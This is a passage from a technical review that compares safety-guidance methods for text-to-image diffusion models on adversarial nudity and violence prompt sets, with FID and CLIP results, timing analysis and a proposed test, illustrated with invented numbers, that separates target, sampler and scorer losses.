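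| Method | Ring-A-Bell, unsafe | UnlearnDiff, unsafe | MMA-Diffusion, unsafe | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
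| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| *Base model, as Tan and colleagues measured it* | 74.7% | 67.6% | 95.2% | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| Modular Energy Steering, CLIP | 10.1% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 20.7 | 31.5 |
| Modular Energy Steering, vision-language model | 1.3% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 21.1 | 31.2 |

The last three rows need their own baseline because Tan and colleagues used 142 UnlearnDiff prompts and a lower threshold for calling the resulting images unsafe. They also report a different FID for the same base model.

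Na and colleagues tested STG on a harder version of Ring-A-Bell with 95 nudity prompts. 92% of the base model's images were unsafe, and three settings of STG lowered this to between 8% and 21%. On COCO, STG improved FID from 23.2 to 22.0 but lowered the CLIP score from 32.0 to 31.1.

Several of these methods have a better FID than the base model, but this does not show that they preserved its abilities, because FID measures distance from real photographs. The base model runs with strong classifier-free guidance, which reduces variety, and Kim and colleagues suggest that their term restores some of it. CLIP scores fall, which suggests a small loss that FID does not show.

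COCO captions are also an easy test because they rarely come near the forbidden subject, so a term with a threshold should stay inactive on most of them. These nudity results don't cover anatomical drawings or classical sculpture, where the earlier sections predict most of the loss. The artist tests come closer to measuring that kind of loss. When Na and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 30% of the images whose prompts requested it, down from 100%. It recognised four other artists' styles in 85% of their images, down from 89%, but this drop could be chance because there were 80 images for those artists.

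The classifier used to evaluate safety is also not always independent of the method being tested. Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow use 515 images selected with NudeNet, and STG uses NudeNet to compute its energy for nudity. Na and colleagues checked their results with a second nudity classifier, and STG kept its advantage, though individual scores changed. Modular Energy Steering steers with other models, so its nudity results are the least exposed to this problem.

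### Why strengths do not compare

Safety-Guided Flow used λ = 0.0015 in the main test and Modular Energy Steering used λ = 10. Both numbers are step sizes, not the λ of the composed distribution. Their effect depends on the number of steps, the scale of the gradient and the point in the sampler where the developer adds the term. Safety-Guided Flow's energy lies between 0 and 2, so composition at λ = 0.0015 could change the relative probability of two images by at most 0.3%. Yet adding the term to SLD cut unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 88.1% to 29.7%. The published code adds up the 515 similarities instead of averaging them, but even then composition could change the relative probability by a factor of only about 2.2, which is too little to explain the drop.

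The same strength setting can also have very different effects in similar methods. Kim, Kim and Park used Stable Diffusion 3 to compare their term with SPELL, which pushes samples out of a fixed radius around each example image. Raising the strength, λ, from 0.03 to 1 increased SPELL's FID from 32.8 to 48.5, while the FID of their method barely changed, from 31.95 to 31.81. To remove Van Gogh's style, Na and colleagues set the strength to 5 when changing the prompt's encoding and to 200 when changing the image directly.

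The same method at the same strength can degrade one generator much more than another. At λ = 10, Modular Energy Steering with CLIP raised FID by 0.2 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but from 29.0 to 56.3 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 25.6 to 35.3 on version 3.5. FID nearly doubled on version 3, which Tan and colleagues describe as slight degradation. Since the term acts only when p exceeds 0.5, it must have altered many harmless images. The scorer matters as much. Replacing a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 1-billion-parameter one raised FID on 1,000 captions from 75 to 143.

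Unsafe rates are also hard to compare across papers. SAFREE's rate on Ring-A-Bell is 27.8% in the Safe Denoiser paper, 8.8% in Tan and colleagues' paper and 64% in Na and colleagues' paper. Na and colleagues attribute such differences to the version of the prompt set. Tan and colleagues also list Safety-Guided Flow at 5.1%, 29.7% and 16.4% on the three prompt sets, but no single system produced all three figures. The 29.7% is for Safety-Guided Flow combined with SLD, and the other two are for Safety-Guided Flow combined with SAFREE.

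### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A trade-off curve can compare methods whose strengths are in different units. The developer runs each method at many strengths and plots the unsafe rate against a measure of lost capability, such as failures on harmless prompts. Changing the strength only moves a method along its own curve. If one method loses less capability at every unsafe rate, it is better on that test. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many unsafe outputs the developer can accept.

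Na and colleagues drew such curves for nudity and violence, with three random seeds per point and all three of SLD's standard settings. STG had the best combination of safety and similarity to the base model's images. However, they measured similarity on the attack prompts, where a safe image should differ from the original. A method that replaces a violent scene with an unrelated peaceful one and a method that changes only the weapon both succeed, but the first scores much lower on similarity. The measure is therefore more useful for showing how much a method changes images than for showing how much it worsens results for legitimate users.

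Their results on newer generators show why testing a single threshold is not enough. The table gives results for STG at three thresholds, and STG acts more often when the threshold is lower. The unsafe rates are for 250 violent prompts, and the CLIP scores are for COCO captions.

| Threshold | SD3, unsafe | SD3, CLIP score | SDXL, unsafe | SDXL, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No STG | 88% | 33.44 | 96% | 33.80 |
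| 0.20 | 58% | 33.42 | 75% | 33.78 |
| 0.18 | 46% | 33.33 | 50% | 33.66 |
| 0.16 | 32% | 32.93 | 23% | 33.02 |

On SDXL, the first 46 points of safety lowered the CLIP score by 0.14, and the next 27 lowered it by another 0.64. A developer who tested only the middle setting would conclude that improving safety barely reduces capability.

The sensible choice is the weakest setting at which the unsafe rate, as measured by an independent judge, falls below a limit fixed in advance. HedgeTune automates a similar search for best-of-n. The developer should then measure the chosen setting again on new prompts to avoid the winner's curse.

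Every set of curves should also include rejection sampling given the same computing time. Modular Energy Steering raised the time per image from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model. In that time, the base model could generate 1.7 or 2.6 images. Rejection sampling would rarely need that many on ordinary prompts, but it would need far more on MMA-Diffusion, where about 95% of base-model images are unsafe. Safe Denoiser adds only 0.02 seconds, so rejection sampling can't seriously compete with it on computing time.

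### When the term should act

Kim, Kim and Park argue that safety guidance matters most in a critical window early in sampling and should then fade. Their proof uses a barrier function h, positive inside the safe set. Let s run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. Near the boundary, they assume that guidance of strength β raises h at a rate of at least mβ, for some constant m, and that the base model's own movement changes h at a rate of at most L|h|. For constant L, their theorem gives, at the end s_c of the window,

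h(s_c) ≥ exp(L·s_c)·h(0) + m·∫ β(u)·exp(L·(s_c − u)) du

The exponential inside the integral is largest for small u, so an early push contributes more to the integral than a late one of the same size.

The bound is right only while the sample is outside the safe set. Once the sample is inside, the assumption allows the base model to pull it back towards the boundary, and an early push leaves more time for that. Suppose L = m = s_c = 1 and a sample starts on the boundary and receives one push of 0.5. If the push comes at the start, the theorem gives h ≥ 1.36 at the end, but the true value is 0.18 if the base model pulls back at the permitted rate. If the push comes at the end, h would be 0.5.

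Early guidance has an advantage if the base model moves samples away from the boundary on both sides, as it does when they are separating into two distinct kinds of picture. A small push before they separate can determine which kind a sample becomes. Experiments are needed to tell whether images with and without nudity separate this way. For a single bell curve, the exact guidance term instead starts weak and reaches full strength at the end.

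In the paper's ablations, which add Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE, early guidance mostly worked best. Kim, Kim and Park varied the guidance window in three ways: they lengthened it at constant strength, lengthened it while keeping the total guidance fixed, and moved a window of fixed length to later steps. In every case, the unsafe rate was lowest when guidance covered only the first 20% or 40% of the schedule. Moving the window is the most direct test of timing, since only the timing changes.

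In the test at constant strength, longer windows produced more unsafe images, which the theorem cannot explain because in it additional guidance can only help. The gradient probably stops pointing towards safety late in sampling, which would break the assumption about m. Kim, Kim and Park suggest that prolonged guidance makes denoising unstable and leaves samples near the unsafe region.

Their memorisation experiment had a different result. They trained a model until it copied its training images, then steered it away from those images. The table shows the 95th percentile of similarity to the training set, where lower means less copying.

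| Share of the schedule with guidance | Similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.2 |
| First 20% | 0.338 | 32.4 |
| First 40% | 0.328 | 35.7 |
| First 60% | 0.334 | 37.0 |
| First 80% | 0.324 | 40.4 |
| First 95% | 0.317 | 43.1 |

The first fifth of the schedule achieved 83% of the largest reduction in copying. But the longest window reduced copying most, at the worst FID, so here timing is a trade-off without a clear cut-off. (The paper's main result for early stopping pairs the similarity from the 40% window with the FID from the 20% window.)

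The best window probably also depends on the scorer. Kim and colleagues stop early because an average of unsafe images acts as noise once the sampler is working on details. A detector such as NudeNet needs a recognisable picture, and STG works well in the middle steps. Tan and colleagues' scorers could separate safe from unsafe prompts early in sampling, at least on average over 100 prompts.

### Safety terms that conflict

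Most developers want to prevent more than one kind of harm, and energies add. With two terms, the composed distribution is proportional to p(x)·exp(−λ₁E₁(x) − λ₂E₂(x)). Putting E₂ in place of capability in the covariance identity gives

d⟨E₂⟩/dλ₁ = −Cov(E₁, E₂)

Strengthening one safety term makes another kind of harm more common if the energies for the two harms are negatively correlated. For example, if a prompt's images without nudity contain blood more often than those with nudity, a stronger nudity term will produce more images with blood, even with perfect scorers and an exact sampler.

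Kim and colleagues have some data on this. They generated images from 10,000 prompts in seven categories of harm, and a classifier called Q16 estimated how likely each image was to be inappropriate. Adding Safe Denoiser to the base model improved every category. Adding it to SLD or SAFREE improved the average but not every category:

| | SLD | SLD + Safe Denoiser | SAFREE | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser |
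|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.144 |
| Self-harm | 0.247 | 0.169 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Hate | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Illegal activity | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.161 |
| Shocking content | 0.158 | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.159 |

The increases are between 0.007 and 0.017, and the paper gives no error bars. With about 1,430 prompts per category, the difference between two independent runs could have a standard error of up to about 0.013. The increases may therefore be due to chance, so they are weak evidence of conflict. They do show that an average can improve while the results for some harms do not.

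Safety terms can also overlap. On MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE alone left 60.1% of images unsafe and Safe Denoiser alone left 63.3%. If each method removed the same share of the unsafe images the other missed as it does on its own, 39.5% would remain. Together they left 46.9%, so the two methods partly fix the same prompts.

Combining several targets in one scorer can make it less sensitive to each of them. Tan and colleagues used CLIP to block up to 18 celebrities at once, and report that the generator still produced other celebrities. Their score averages over the names before taking a logarithm, so an image that matches one name out of 18 scores log 18, or 2.9, lower than it would if that name were the only target, and is less likely to pass the threshold. The reported results do not show this failure, but the evaluation used a smaller CLIP model, which may make the same errors as the scorer.

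### A test that separates the three losses

A drop in quality after steering could come from the target, the sampler or the scorer. None of the papers on the four later methods separates them, though a developer can do it with ordinary samples and no new theory. For a hard rule, the test needs three sets of outputs for the same prompts:

1. A base sample, drawn from the unchanged model.
2. A reference sample, consisting of the base outputs that the scorer accepts.
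3. A guided sample, from the system under test.

Keeping only accepted outputs is rejection sampling, so the reference sample follows the exact conditional distribution. The difference in capability between the base and reference samples is the loss caused by the target itself. The difference between the reference and guided samples is the sampling error. An independent judge labels all three sets, and its disagreements with the scorer reveal the scorer's errors.

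The developer has to build the reference separately for each prompt and give every prompt the same weight. Pooling all accepted outputs would give more weight to prompts that the base model answers safely, and this shift in the mix of prompts would look like a change in capability. Measures such as FID and the Vendi score also need equal sample sizes.

For a graded energy, the developer keeps every base output and weights it by exp(−λE(x)). The weighted average of capability within each prompt then replaces the reference sample's average. A low effective sample size can indicate that a few outputs dominate the weighted average.

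A step size such as STG's has no corresponding λ, so the developer can instead increase λ until the weighted mean energy equals the guided sample's mean energy. The composed distribution has the smallest KL from the base model for that mean energy, so the comparison shows how much further the sampler moved from the base model than it needed to for that mean energy. When the intended λ is known, it is worth comparing the sampler with the reference at both the intended λ and the matched λ. A sampler that matches the reference only at a higher λ than intended is too strong, and one that matches at no λ is distorting the distribution in some other way.

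### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 images from a base model, with the same proportions for every prompt. Task success means the image matches the prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Base images | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts, judge says safe | 8,400 | 6,720 |
| Scorer accepts, judge says unsafe | 100 | 80 |
| Scorer rejects, judge says safe | 700 | 665 |
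| Scorer rejects, judge says unsafe | 800 | 735 |

The developer then draws 10,000 images from the guided sampler. The scorer rejects 100, all unsafe, and the judge finds another 300 unsafe images among the rest.

| Sample | Task success | Unsafe according to the scorer | Unsafe according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 82.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Reference (scorer accepts) | 80.0% | 0% | 1.2% |
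| Guided | 71.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Guidance lowers task success by 11 points. The target accounts for 2 of them and the sampler for 9. The developer can split the target's 2 points further by using the 9,100 base images that the judge labels safe, which have a success rate of 81.2%. A perfect scorer would therefore have lowered success by 0.8 points, and this scorer's mistakes account for the other 1.2.

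The scorer rejects 7.7% of the safe images and misses 11% of the unsafe ones. Among the images it accepts, steering raises the share that the judge finds unsafe from 1.2% in the reference sample to 3.0% in the guided sample. This increase is the sign of scorer exploitation in this test.

This developer should replace the sampler before improving the scorer, because rejection sampling would need only 1.18 draws per image, lose 2 points instead of 11, and return fewer unsafe images. If the reference sample had scored 72%, a better sampler could have recovered only one point, and the developer would have to examine the energy instead.

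### How many samples the test needs

If a developer sees no violations in n independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

at 95% confidence. For 500 samples this is 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples without a single violation. The small prompt sets behind the published comparisons allow much weaker conclusions. Modular Energy Steering's 1.3% on Ring-A-Bell is one unsafe image out of 79, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.9%.

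These limits hold only for prompts like the ones tested. Fifty images from each of ten prompts are also much weaker evidence about new prompts than one image from each of 500. The judge's errors limit how low a rate of unsafe images the test can reliably measure. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe images, most of the 1.2% flagged in the invented reference sample could be false alarms, so people would need to check the flagged images.

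The capability loss due to the target is easier to measure precisely than the sampling error, because the reference sample is part of the base sample. In the invented example, the 2-point loss has a standard error of about 0.13 points if the images are independent. The sampling error is estimated by comparing two separate sets of images, so its standard error is larger, about 0.6 points.

Reference samples take a long time to generate when safe outputs are rare. On MMA-Diffusion, NudeNet rates 3.8% of the base model's images as safe, so 500 reference images would take about 13,000 draws, or nearly 12 hours at 3.2 seconds each. At an acceptance rate of 0.1%, they would take 18 days. Weighting does not help, because a few outputs would carry nearly all the weight. The test is therefore most practical on harmless and borderline prompts, where legitimate users would also notice a loss of capability.
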